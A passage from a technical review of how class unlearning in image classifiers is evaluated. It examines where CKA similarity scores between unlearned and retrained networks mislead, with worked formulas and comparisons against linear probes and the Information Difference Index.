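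Yong and colleagues also tested whether the mismatch lies mainly along the direction in which retraining moves the airplane features. They split the features into a component along that direction and a component perpendicular to it, and computed forget-set CKA for each. As controls, they repeated the split with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions that lead from one retrained network to another. For the original network and both POUR versions, similarity was lower along the retraining direction than in either control, and higher in the remaining directions. These networks therefore differ from retrained ones mainly along the retraining direction. SCRUB showed no such concentration compared with random directions, and Amnesiac and UNSIR scored below 0.1 on both components, so the pattern does not hold for all unlearning methods.

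### Earlier layers

These results come from the last layer before the classifier. At the three earlier layers that Yong and colleagues examined, the original network already had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. Most unlearned networks scored about the same, and only Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, which damage the retained classes, scored clearly lower. The cosines for the shifts were close to 0 at those layers. A method that changed nothing could therefore score about 0.9 against a retrained network at an early layer.

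Vision Transformers behave similarly. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared the original, retrained and unlearned networks layer by layer on CIFAR-100 and found high similarity between all pairs in the early layers and larger differences in the later blocks.

Unlearned networks looked closer to retrained ones under SVCCA, but the profile across the layers was similar. Yong and colleagues did not compute a retraining interval for SVCCA, so it is still unclear whether the verdicts would hold under a different measure.

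### Matched seeds

In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) use repeated training more simply. Without further training, their unlearning method subtracts from each layer's weights a part calculated from that layer's inputs for forgotten and retained images. They ran it and six other methods with five seeds each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using corresponding seeds for the original and retrained networks.

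They then plot each method by its CKA similarity to the original network (horizontal axis) and to the retrained network (vertical axis). This separates the two kinds of low score in the previous experiment. Networks that kept their old features lie to the right, and those with ruined features lie at the bottom left. Kwon and colleagues place ideal unlearning towards the top left, and report that their method, with its strength tuned on accuracy, comes closest to the retrained network.

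They also compare the reference networks across seeds. The retrained point is the CKA between networks retrained with different seeds, which is below 1, and they describe this as a realistic upper bound. The original point is the similarity between original networks with different seeds. The two points are therefore comparable, and neither is a perfect score produced by comparing a network with itself.

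The target is the retrained model's point, not the corner of the plot, because the original and retrained networks were both trained on the retained classes.

Kwon and colleagues apply the same idea to accuracy. Their measure, called Tug-of-War, is 1 when two networks have the same accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and falls as their accuracies differ. Two retrained networks scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.985 on CIFAR-100. One setting of the new method scored 0.988 on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than retraining. Differences this small are best treated as ties, since a method can't imitate retraining better than retraining does. The protocol has no rule comparable to the one with 10,000 resamples for deciding when a CKA score is too far from the upper bound.

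### Why the same comparison gives 0.26 and 0.58

Le and colleagues measured a forget-set CKA of 0.26 between an original and a retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while Yong and colleagues measured 0.58 for the same comparison. This gap of 0.32 is larger than the 0.22 distance between the original and retrained networks in Yong and colleagues' study.

Missing centring is unlikely to be the cause, because it would normally push every score up, and both groups report some very low ones.

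The training recipes offer two better explanations. Yong and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 networks from weights already trained on CIFAR-100 for 30 epochs (passes through the data). CIFAR-100 has no airplane class, so the retrained networks still had no labelled airplanes to learn from, but they began with the same kind of useful features as the original. That would make all the networks more alike, raising the score between two retrained networks as well as between an original and a retrained one.

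The other explanation is how closely the networks fit their training data. Le and colleagues trained to 99.99% accuracy, while Yong and colleagues stopped early, when their original network had reached about 98.4%. As training continues, the original network's representations of all airplanes move towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Forget-set CKA subtracts the average airplane representation and rescales what remains. For a strongly collapsed class, it therefore compares tiny differences between airplanes in θo with their much wider spread in θr, and there is little reason for the two to agree. In a less collapsed network, the airplanes still differ in ways that a retrained network would also pick up, such as whether the background is sky or runway.

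Neither group varied these choices separately, so their experiments don't show how much each contributes. Le and colleagues also changed the first layers of ResNet-18 to suit small images, which may have had some effect.

The two studies agree more closely on how much POUR-D raises forget-set CKA from its starting point. The increase is 0.05 in both, from 0.26 to 0.31 in the first and from 0.58 to 0.63 in the second. In the second study, this is about a quarter of the way to a retrained network. We can't calculate that fraction for the first study because nobody measured how similar its retrained networks are to one another.

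The similarity between retrained networks also depends on the architecture. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) removed 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and compared several unlearned and retrained networks with one retrained reference. With ViT-Tiny, a small vision Transformer, the other retrained networks were much more similar to the reference than any unlearned network was. With ResNet-56, the retrained networks were much less similar to the reference, and the unlearning method AMUN scored as high as they did or slightly higher. A tester with only one retrained ResNet-56 could not tell whether AMUN had come unusually close to retraining or whether retrained networks differ so much from one another that its score was unremarkable.

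Dolgova and colleagues respond by comparing groups of networks. They take the main patterns of variation across a fixed set of images in each of 20 retrained networks, and cluster similar patterns. For each cluster, they check whether any of 20 unlearned networks has a similar pattern, giving stronger patterns more weight. They calibrate the threshold for a match on two independent groups of retrained networks, which should differ little. Larger groups agree better because they are more likely to contain a match for every pattern. This comparison depends less on any single random seed, but it needs 20 training runs for the retrained standard and 20 more for each unlearning method.

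### A floor and a ceiling

A CKA score between an unlearned and a retrained network should be read alongside two other scores. The floor is the untouched original's score against the retrained network. An unlearning method has to beat it to have achieved anything, though damaged networks can fall below it. The ceiling is the score between separately retrained networks. In the simple model used for the ImageNet results, a network that had forgotten perfectly would score the same against θr as a second retrained network does, so there is no reason to aim for a higher score.

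With both, a tester can express a result as a share of the distance:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\mathrm{CKA}(\theta_u,\theta_r) - \mathrm{CKA}(\theta_o,\theta_r)}{\mathrm{CKA}(\theta_r',\theta_r) - \mathrm{CKA}(\theta_o,\theta_r)}$$

where $\theta_r'$ is another retrained network. For the forget-set scores of Yong and colleagues, the floor is 0.580 and the ceiling is 0.800. This puts POUR-D at 23%, POUR-P at 21%, SSD at 10% and SCRUB at −29%. If the ceiling were at either end of the retraining interval, POUR-D's result would still be between 20% and 25%, so the choice of retrained network hardly matters here.

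The formula is not useful when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal. For retain-set CKA they are 0.916 and 0.926, so POUR-P, at 0.915, would have a progress of −10% despite being only 0.001 below the floor. In such cases it is more sensible to check whether the score has dropped well below both.

Estimating the ceiling requires at least two retrained networks, and two give only a single value, with no indication of how much it varies. Three networks give three pairs, five give ten and ten give 45. The floor also varies with the seed, so it is best to train more than one original network and run the unlearning method on each. All the networks must share the same training recipe, because a ceiling of 0.80 from networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 may be quite wrong for networks trained from random weights. The tester must also use the same images and layer throughout. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10,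 training all ten retrained networks takes less than one GPU-hour in total, so there is little reason to leave them out of a study at that scale.

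## Mathematical analysis of what CKA misses and exaggerates

Comparing retrained networks with one another shows how high CKA can realistically go, but not what makes it rise or fall. CKA can be high even when one network separates the forgotten class from the rest and the other doesn't, and it can be low for two networks that label every image the same way. How large these errors are depends on the number of images, the share that belong to the forgotten class and the directions in which the features vary.

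### Shifting a whole class

Yong and colleagues' counterexample shifts a retrained network's features for the forgotten class by a fixed vector that the final layer ignores, which leaves both forget-set and retain-set CKA at 1. The shift is still easy to detect, since they prove that a linear function of the features, $\ell(h) = w \cdot h + b$, changes by the same nonzero amount on every forgotten image unless $w$ is perpendicular to the added vector.

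The shift does change CKA if the tester mixes forgotten and retained images. Let p be the share of forgotten images among the n images, and let c be the length of the shift. After centring, the features of each forgotten image have moved by (1 − p)c, and those of each retained image have moved by pc in the opposite direction. If the features did not previously vary in that direction, the shift only adds a rank-one term with nonzero eigenvalue c²np(1 − p) to the centred Gram matrix.

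Take an idealised network retrained on CIFAR-10 without cats. Each of the nine retained classes has collapsed to a single point at distance m from the centre, the points are equally far apart, and the cats lie evenly spread over them. CKA between this network and its shifted copy is then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.065\,(c/m)^4}}$$

| Length of the shift (c/m) | CKA on all images |
|---|---|
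| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.04 |

Without the shift, a cat has exactly the same features as the other images at its point, but any shift, however small, lets a single threshold separate every cat from everything else. The cats are therefore just as easy to find when c/m is 1 as when it is 10, although the CKA scores are 0.97 and 0.04 respectively. In a real network, the features would already vary somewhat along the ignored direction, so the shift would have to be larger than that variation to separate the cats.

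Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived the limit for any set of features. Written for a shifted class, it is

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mu_f\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\mu_f$ is the class's mean before the shift, measured from the centre of all the images, and $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of the centred features. $D$ is the effective number of dimensions, which equals 9 if the features vary equally in nine directions and is close to 1 if one direction dominates.

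When c is very large, the shift accounts for nearly all of the new Gram matrix, so the matrix is close to $c^2 ss^{\top}$, where the vector s has entries 1 − p for shifted images and −p for the others. CKA therefore measures only how well the old Gram matrix matches the split between shifted and unshifted images. In the idealised retrained network, $\mu_f$ is zero, so CKA's limit is zero. If a network has C equally spaced, collapsed classes and one of them shifts, the limit is $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, or 0.33 for ten classes and 0.10 for a hundred.

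This affects the measurements of Lee and colleagues, who compute CKA between the unlearned and original networks on test images from all the forgotten classes, and count a low score as strong forgetting. With 100 forgotten classes, shifting just one of them far enough could lower the score to about 0.10 without making any class harder to recognise, so a low score needs support from another test.

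#### Experiments with shifted features

Davari and colleagues first tested the effect on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away. CKA between the old and new positions quickly fell below 0.2, although no point had moved relative to the others in its cube. RBF CKA also fell, except with a narrow kernel (σ at 0.2 times the median distance). The narrow kernel is hard to use on a single class because it needs many images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that narrow-kernel scores became stable only with 30,000 ImageNet images, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA.

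They then took the last-layer features of a CIFAR-10 network for 10,000 training images and found planes that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. When they moved the features of one class in a direction that crossed none of these planes, CKA with the original features dropped towards 0. The same linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly using either the original or the moved features.

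In a third experiment, they trained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They could also make the table of scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot. In one of the altered networks, part of a single class had moved away from all the other images, although the training objective did not require this. An unlearning method that trained directly for low CKA with θo could probably achieve a low score in the same way.

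The researchers say many applications may never involve such shifts, and they did not intend to discredit CKA. They advise particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled. Class unlearning seems more likely than most applications to cause these shifts, because it acts on one class and can easily move that class's representations together. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also proves that linear CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same function, so a low score doesn't show that two networks behave differently.

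### When the forgotten class is a small share of the images

A class that makes up a share p of the images affects 1 − (1 − p)² of the entries in the Gram matrix. With classes of equal size, that is 19% for one class in ten and 0.2% for one in a thousand. The entries differ in size, so these percentages don't determine how far the CKA score can fall.

To estimate that, suppose the original network has C equally spaced, collapsed classes. A second network spreads the images of one class evenly over the other C − 1, which are again equally spaced, and has no random differences from the first. This is about as complete as forgetting can be, and CKA between the two networks over all the images is

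$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{(C-1)(C-2)}}{C} \approx 1 - \frac{1.5}{C}$$

The tester can make the change much more visible by taking half the images from the forgotten class and half from the retained classes in equal numbers. The same calculation then gives the last column:

| Classes | Entries affected | CKA, all classes equally common | CKA, half from the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
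| 100 | 2% | 0.985 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.9985 | 0.03 |

Forgetting a class completely would therefore lower CKA by only 0.015 on an ordinary CIFAR-100 sample, but by 0.90 on the half-and-half sample. The retraining interval for retain-set CKA on CIFAR-10 is wider than 0.015, so random variation between seeds could easily hide the smaller drop.

Measuring CKA on the forget set alone also avoids dilution, but the score no longer depends on where the class lies relative to the others. With a sample split evenly between the forget set and other classes, the score still depends on that position and would change if the class shifted far enough. None of the four unlearning papers whose image choices were compared earlier uses such a sample.

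Kim and colleagues reduced dilution differently, by removing ImageNet classes that resemble the test data. When they removed 100 random classes, CKA between the original and retrained networks was 0.90 on Office-Home, 0.82 on CUB and 0.82 on DomainNet-126. When they removed the 100 classes closest to each dataset, it fell to 0.83, 0.70 and 0.80. The drop is clear on CUB and very small on DomainNet-126, as with k-NN accuracy. Even in this harder setting, the fine-tuned network was slightly less similar to the retrained network than the original was, with CKA of 0.82, 0.67 and 0.79.

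### When there are too few images

The ordinary CKA estimate is too high in small samples. The diagonal entries of each Gram matrix come from comparing an image with itself, so they are always positive. They raise the CKA between two unrelated networks even if the rest of their Gram matrices have nothing in common.

Suppose each network has d features that vary equally and independently, and that the two networks have nothing in common. The calculation has three steps:

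1. A diagonal entry is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. An entry off the diagonal is a sum of d products that can be positive or negative, so it averages zero and has a typical size of √d.
2. When the tester multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, the n diagonal products add up to about nd², while the others largely cancel.
3. The squared Frobenius norm of each matrix is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from the rest.

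Dividing the result of step 2 by that of step 3 gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

For the 512 features of ResNet-18, the scores for unrelated networks would be:

| Images | Example | CKA of unrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Test images of one CIFAR-100 class | 0.84 |
| 500 | Training images of one CIFAR-100 class | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | Test images of one CIFAR-10 class | 0.34 |
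| 5,000 | Training images of one CIFAR-10 class | 0.09 |

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an almost identical formula, with n + 1 in place of n, and a version for networks of different widths. To test the effect, it compares a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that have between 10 and 250,000 columns. The ordinary score rose from about 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns increased, as the formula predicts, although all the numbers were random.

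They found the same problem when they compared ResNet-18 with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Shuffling the scans so they no longer matched the images barely lowered the ordinary CKA score. A tester can check forget-set CKA the same way, by shuffling the cats in one network's table of features. Any score that remains cannot come from similarities in how the two networks represent individual cats.

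#### Why collapse matters within a class

Real features do not vary equally in all directions, and the effective dimension D then takes the place of d. If the true CKA between two networks is ρ and both have effective dimension D, the ordinary estimate is roughly

$$\frac{n\rho + D}{n + D}$$

Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a collapsed network's features vary mainly in the nine directions that separate the class means, so D is about 9. With 10,000 images, the estimate is then too high by less than 0.001.

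Within a single collapsed class, CKA compares only the small differences that remain between images. These may be spread over many directions, so D could be much larger, while n is only 500 or 5,000.

For example, with 500 images and D = 500, true scores of 0.58 and 0.80 would appear as 0.79 and 0.90, which halves the gap between them. Expressing a result as a share of the distance between floor and ceiling cancels this error if every network has the same D, but D probably differs between a collapsed original and a retrained network that never learned the class.

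The bias was probably modest in Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Their forget set has 5,000 images, and UNSIR's CKA was only 0.017, well below the 0.09 expected of unrelated features with 512 equal dimensions. The bias could be much larger for one class of CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Le and colleagues' forget-set CKA of 0.57 for POUR-D on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret without knowing D.

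#### The debiased estimate

The remedy is the correction that Nguyen and colleagues used in their minibatch version of CKA, which Song and colleagues worked out in 2012. Murphy and colleagues give an equivalent form that is easier to apply. Set the diagonal of a Gram matrix A to zero, then replace every other entry with

$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{\ell} a_{i\ell} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,\ell} a_{k\ell}$$

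Debiased CKA does the same for the second matrix and takes the cosine between the two as usual. In Murphy and colleagues' experiments, the debiased score stayed near zero for random and shuffled data. It was positive, though small, only when the scans matched the images.

Debiased CKA can be negative. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) interprets a value near zero as no more agreement than chance would produce. Debiased estimates from small samples are still imprecise. In the earlier four-image example, the debiased score between the original and retrained networks is −0.5, while the ordinary score is 0.

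Sampling only some of the neurons also biases the score. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that when both inputs and neurons are sampled, Song's correction can make the score far too low, even for two perfectly aligned systems. It offers an estimator that corrects for both biases. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) traces the biases to comparing an input with itself and a neuron with itself, and proposes a distance with an unbiased estimator. The bias from sampling neurons matters most for brain recordings, which capture few of them. In an image classifier the tester can record all 512 features, so Song's correction is usually enough.

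### When a few directions dominate

CKA gives each direction a weight that depends on the square of its variance, so a large change in a minor direction hardly affects the score. Suppose a tester keeps only the k directions with the most variance and deletes the rest. CKA between the full and reduced features is exactly

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

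If a network's features have nine directions with variance 1 and a tenth with variance 0.1, the CKA between the features before and after deleting the tenth direction is √(9/9.01), or about 0.9994. That tenth direction could be the only one that separates cats from dogs. An unlearned network could therefore keep it and still recognise cats, while having almost perfect CKA with a network that lacks it.

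Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on the language model BERT. They deleted directions from its last layer, starting with those of least variance, until the measured difference exceeded the usual difference between models trained from two different seeds. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining directions to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

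| Measure | Directions deleted before it registers a change | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one network's features to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the directions that contribute most to the layer's features.

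*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeats the test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a setting closer to the unlearning experiments. Averaged over the first and last layers, CKA registered a change only after 99% of the directions had been removed, compared with about 90% for the paper's own measure.

CKA reacts strongly to changes in the leading direction. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that vision features reduced to their top 300 directions still had a CKA of 0.97 with the full features. In a test on synthetic data, however, deleting just the leading direction produced a large drop in CKA. An unlearning method that stretched this direction might therefore seem to have changed a great deal while leaving the finer details of the forgotten class intact.

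*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows why Procrustes does better than CKA. Its theoretical analysis uses a score closely related to Procrustes that depends on a direction's variance rather than its square. In the ten-direction example, that score falls to √(9/9.1), or 0.994. The drop is about ten times larger than with CKA, but still small enough to overlook.

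Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes did better than CKA in some of their broader tests but not all. They ranked networks by their similarity to a reference network and checked whether the ranking matched differences in classifier accuracy. When the networks differed in how many directions had been deleted, the rank correlation was 0.75 for CKA and 0.86 for Procrustes. When they differed in depth, CKA did slightly better. No measure usefully predicted how well image networks trained from different seeds would perform on corrupted photographs, with correlations of 0.06 or less.

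### When a few images dominate

A small group of unusual images can also control the score, and by Davari and colleagues' formula, even a single image can if its representation moves far enough. With 10,000 images, nine effective dimensions and an image of average length, CKA approaches about 0.0003 as that image moves further away. But the image would have to move more than 30 times the average length before it affected the score as much as one of the main directions. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a single image also had to move much further than a whole class to lower CKA.

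Something similar happens in large networks without any tampering. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studied very deep or wide ResNets in which many consecutive layers have almost identical CKA scores. It traced the pattern to a small group of images whose values along the first principal direction are orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10 and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed.

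When nearly all the variance in each network's representations lies in one direction, CKA reduces to the squared cosine between those two directions. Two networks can then have a low score mainly because one responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones. Excluding the 10% most dominant images eliminated the pattern in all three networks examined, and excluding 1% was enough in one of them.

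This could matter for forgetting because backgrounds correlate with classes. Many airplane photographs have a blue background, for example, so a test on the airplane class might include many dominant images for one seed and few for another. No unlearning study has shown that this happens. The effect occurs in hidden layers of networks that are large for their dataset, while most unlearning researchers measure CKA just before the classifier of a ResNet-18. A simple precaution is to remove the images with the largest values along the first direction and check whether the score changes much.

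### Similarity that comes from the images

Two photographs with the same colours and layout tend to get similar features in almost any network, trained or not. This similarity appears in both networks' Gram matrices and raises CKA, even if the networks have learned nothing in common.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first-layer features of two pairs of ResNets on 20 CIFAR-10 images. One pair was two networks scrambled with random noise, and the other was a network trained on ImageNet and a copy of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The scrambled pair had a higher CKA (0.99) than the trained pair (0.95).

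Their correction, deconfounded CKA, removes the part of each Gram matrix that the raw images can explain:

1. Compute a third Gram matrix, $K^0$, from the pixels.
2. Find the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits the network's Gram matrix K, which is $\alpha = \langle K, K^0\rangle_F / \lVert K^0\rVert_F^2$.
3. Subtract it, leaving $K - \alpha K^0$.
4. Remove any negative eigenvalues, so that the result is again a valid Gram matrix, and rescale it.
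5. Do the same for the other network and compute CKA from the two corrected matrices.

The scores became 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the expected order. With only 20 images, small-sample bias may also have contributed to the 0.99. But Cui and colleagues also found evidence for the confounding effect on the full CIFAR-10 test set. They checked how often networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA identified 0% or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how the researchers made the random networks, while the corrected version identified all of them.

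From the fifth block onwards, neither version identified more than 4%. The correction therefore helps mainly in early layers, where the features still resemble the input. Davari and colleagues found high early-layer CKA among a normally trained network, an untrained one and one trained on random labels, although their filters looked very different. The same effect may partly explain why Yong and colleagues found early-layer scores of about 0.9 even for the original network.

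The images probably matter less at the last layer, but they may still affect forget-set CKA. Two retrained networks might both give similar features to cats on dark sofas because the photographs are alike, even if neither network has learned anything about cats. Subtracting the pixel similarities could also remove real information if a network uses colour or background to recognise a class. A more cautious approach is to report the CKA between the unlearned network and an untrained one as an additional baseline.

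### Corrections in the unlearning studies

The main safeguard in the unlearning studies is calibration against retrained networks, which helps with any error that affects all the networks about equally. If small samples or similar photographs raise the score between θu and θr, they usually also raise the score between two retrained networks, so a tester who compares the two scores is less likely to be misled.

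Calibration does not help with a shifted class. Yong and colleagues' counterexample and the network it was built from have exactly the same forget-set CKA with other retrained networks. The counterexample would therefore normally fall inside the retraining interval. Replacing CKA with Procrustes would not help either, because Procrustes also centres the features first.

However, their comparison of average shifts could detect the added vector, because the vector changes the average features of the forgotten class and therefore the direction from θo to θu. If the vector is perpendicular to the shifts that retraining produces, it needs to be only about a fifth as long to push the cosine below the range for retrained networks.

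The CKA formulas printed by Kim, Le, Yong and their respective colleagues do not correct for small samples, and the studies do not appear to use deconfounding. Applying either correction, or using a half-and-half sample of images, requires no extra training. Yong and colleagues repeated their measurements with SVCCA, but SVCCA discards the directions with little variation, so it is a poor check for traces of a class in those directions.

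## Do linear probes, information measures and relearning agree with CKA?

Linear probes, information measures and relearning tests often disagree with CKA, and sometimes with one another. CKA measures how similarly two networks represent the same images. Someone who has asked a company to delete data may care more about whether anyone can recover the forgotten class from the network. A linear probe tests this by training a new final layer on the network's features. The Information Difference Index (IDI) estimates how much the features reveal about which images belong to the forget set. A relearning test fine-tunes the network on a few forgotten examples and measures how fast it relearns the class.

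### Linear probes

Yong and colleagues probed the same CIFAR-10 networks that they had compared by CKA. For each network they froze everything before the final layer and trained a new final layer for ten epochs on the full training set with its true labels, airplanes included. The table gives the new layer's accuracy, with the earlier CKA scores for comparison:

| Network | Probe accuracy, airplanes (%) | Probe accuracy, other classes (%) | Forget-set CKA with retrained networks |
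|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2 | 98.1 | 0.580 |
| Retrained | 45.1 | 98.3 | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 46.0 | 98.1 | 0.517 |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.4 | 85.2 | 0.443 |
| UNSIR | 54.2 | 23.9 | 0.017 |
| SSD | 70.2 | 97.4 | 0.603 |
| POUR-D | 70.2 | 96.5 | 0.630 |
| Amnesiac | 74.7 | 97.5 | 0.087 |
| POUR-P | 83.4 | 98.1 | 0.627 |

By the linear probe, SCRUB is almost indistinguishable from retraining and POUR-P is the furthest from it. By CKA, POUR-P is much nearer to retraining than SCRUB is. SCRUB moves 98% of the way from the original network to a retrained one by the probe, but −29% by CKA, meaning that it moves away from the retrained network. Across the seven methods, the two measures of closeness to retraining have a rank correlation of about −0.3, which is no evidence of a relationship in either direction with so few methods. The two POUR versions differ by 13 points in probe accuracy but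 by only 0.003 in CKA.

The disagreement makes sense because a probe needs only one direction that separates airplanes from everything else, and that direction can have so little variance that it barely affects CKA. Forget-set CKA also doesn't measure where the airplanes lie relative to the other classes, which the probe depends on. SCRUB may well have moved the airplanes in among the retained classes, as retraining does, but arranged them differently relative to one another.

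Probe accuracy on the forgotten class can also be misleading when the network's features are damaged. A probe on UNSIR's features labels 54% of airplanes correctly, fairly close to the retrained network's 45%, but it labels only 24% of the other images correctly, so the features have become poor for every class.

The 45% depends heavily on how the tester trains the probe. Jeon and colleagues trained new final layers on a random 2% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the forgotten class was at most 41% for a retrained network, but over 82% for networks unlearned with SalUn, random labelling and Bad Teacher (a method that uses an incompetent network as a teacher). In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression instead. Its accuracy on the forgotten class, averaged over all ten CIFAR-10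 classes, was 91.8% for retrained networks and 98.0% for networks unlearned with SalUn.

The gap between a retrained network and one that still has the class is therefore 53 points in one study and 6 in another. A likely cause is how long the probes were trained. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which features vary most, so a briefly trained probe finds a class only if it stands out along those directions. If that is right, a linear classifier may still be able to separate airplanes in the retrained network, despite the 45% score. The networks and classes also differed between the studies, so a probe score means little unless the tester has probed a retrained network in the same way.

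### The Information Difference Index

IDI looks at several layers and expresses the result on a fixed scale. Let $Z_\ell$ be the features after block ℓ of the network, and let Y be 1 for an image in the forget set and 0 for any other. The mutual information $I(Z_\ell;Y)$ measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about Y. If one class in ten is forgotten, it can be at most 0.47 bits, which means that the features identify every forgotten image. Jeon and colleagues add up the excess over the retrained network and divide by the original network's excess:

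$$\mathrm{IDI}(\theta_u) = \frac{\sum_\ell \left( I(Z^{(u)}_\ell;Y) - I(Z^{(r)}_\ell;Y) \right)}{\sum_\ell \left( I(Z^{(o)}_\ell;Y) - I(Z^{(r)}_\ell;Y) \right)}$$

The retrained network scores 0 and the original scores 1. A method that edits only the final layer also scores exactly 1, even if its outputs look good. A negative score means the features contain less information about the forget set than a retrained network's do. In practice, the sum covers only the last few blocks, because earlier ones hardly differ between the original and retrained networks.

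Nobody can calculate the mutual information of 512 features directly, so the researchers estimate it by training a classifier:

1. Freeze the network up to block ℓ.
2. Give the later layers new random weights and add a linear layer that outputs a vector $f(z)$.
3. Create two trainable vectors, $g(1)$ for forgotten images and $g(0)$ for retained ones.
4. Train the new parts so that each image's vector matches the vector for its own group, by maximising the following average over a batch of K images:

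$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp\left(f(z_k)\cdot g(y_k)\right)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(f(z_k)\cdot g(y_j)\right)}$$

The estimate is the highest value reached. It is a lower bound, so a poorly trained classifier makes a network appear to have forgotten more than it has. Like a probe, the procedure learns from labelled examples of the forgotten class, but its classifier is more flexible.

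On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, SalUn had an IDI of 0.94, random labelling 0.83, gradient ascent 0.33 and SCRUB −0.06. These scores agree with the probes that SalUn keeps nearly all the information about the removed class, while SCRUB scores about the same as retraining. An untrained network scored −1.28, so the sign helps detect damage.

SCRUB's good result does not carry over to harder settings. Its IDI was 0.52 when Jeon and colleagues removed five ImageNet classes. Yong and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 and found that it failed even at the output, where the network still labelled 68% of the forgotten class correctly.

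### Two ways of reading CKA on ImageNet

Lee and colleagues removed 100 random ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50, then measured IDI and CKA with the original network, counting a lower CKA as better. One of their baselines was COLA, which Jeon and colleagues had proposed together with IDI. COLA first pulls each retained class into a tight cluster, which is meant to force the forgotten images into those clusters, and then trains the whole network on the retain set.

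| Network | CKA with original | Gap to the retrained network's CKA | IDI (absolute value) | Retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.862 | 0 | 0 | 84.5 |
| COLA | 0.893 | 0.031 | 0.867 | 72.6 |
| DUCK | 0.902 | 0.040 | 0.538 | 71.2 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.960 | 0.098 | 0.778 | 79.5 |
| SCAR | 0.970 | 0.108 | 0.774 | 79.0 |
| DELETE | 0.972 | 0.110 | 0.726 | 80.1 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.695 | 0.167 | 0.403 | 75.8 |
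| SCRUB | 0.526 | 0.336 | 0.702 | 67.5 |
| EC | 0.387 | 0.475 | 0.051 | 72.6 |
| SalUn | 0.091 | 0.771 | 0.421 | 39.8 |
| Random labelling | 0.034 | 0.828 | 0.508 | 9.6 |

If lower scores are better, EC, the researchers' own method, beats every method that leaves the network in reasonable condition. If the goal is to match the retrained network, COLA ranks first and EC third from last. IDI is consistent with the first reading, since EC has the best IDI score in the table and COLA the worst.

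Two networks can differ from the original by the same amount in different ways, so a network whose CKA with the original is close to the retrained network's may still not resemble the retrained network. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so the two networks' scores with the original limit what their score with each other can be. For COLA and the retrained network, that score could be anywhere from 0.54 to almost 1.

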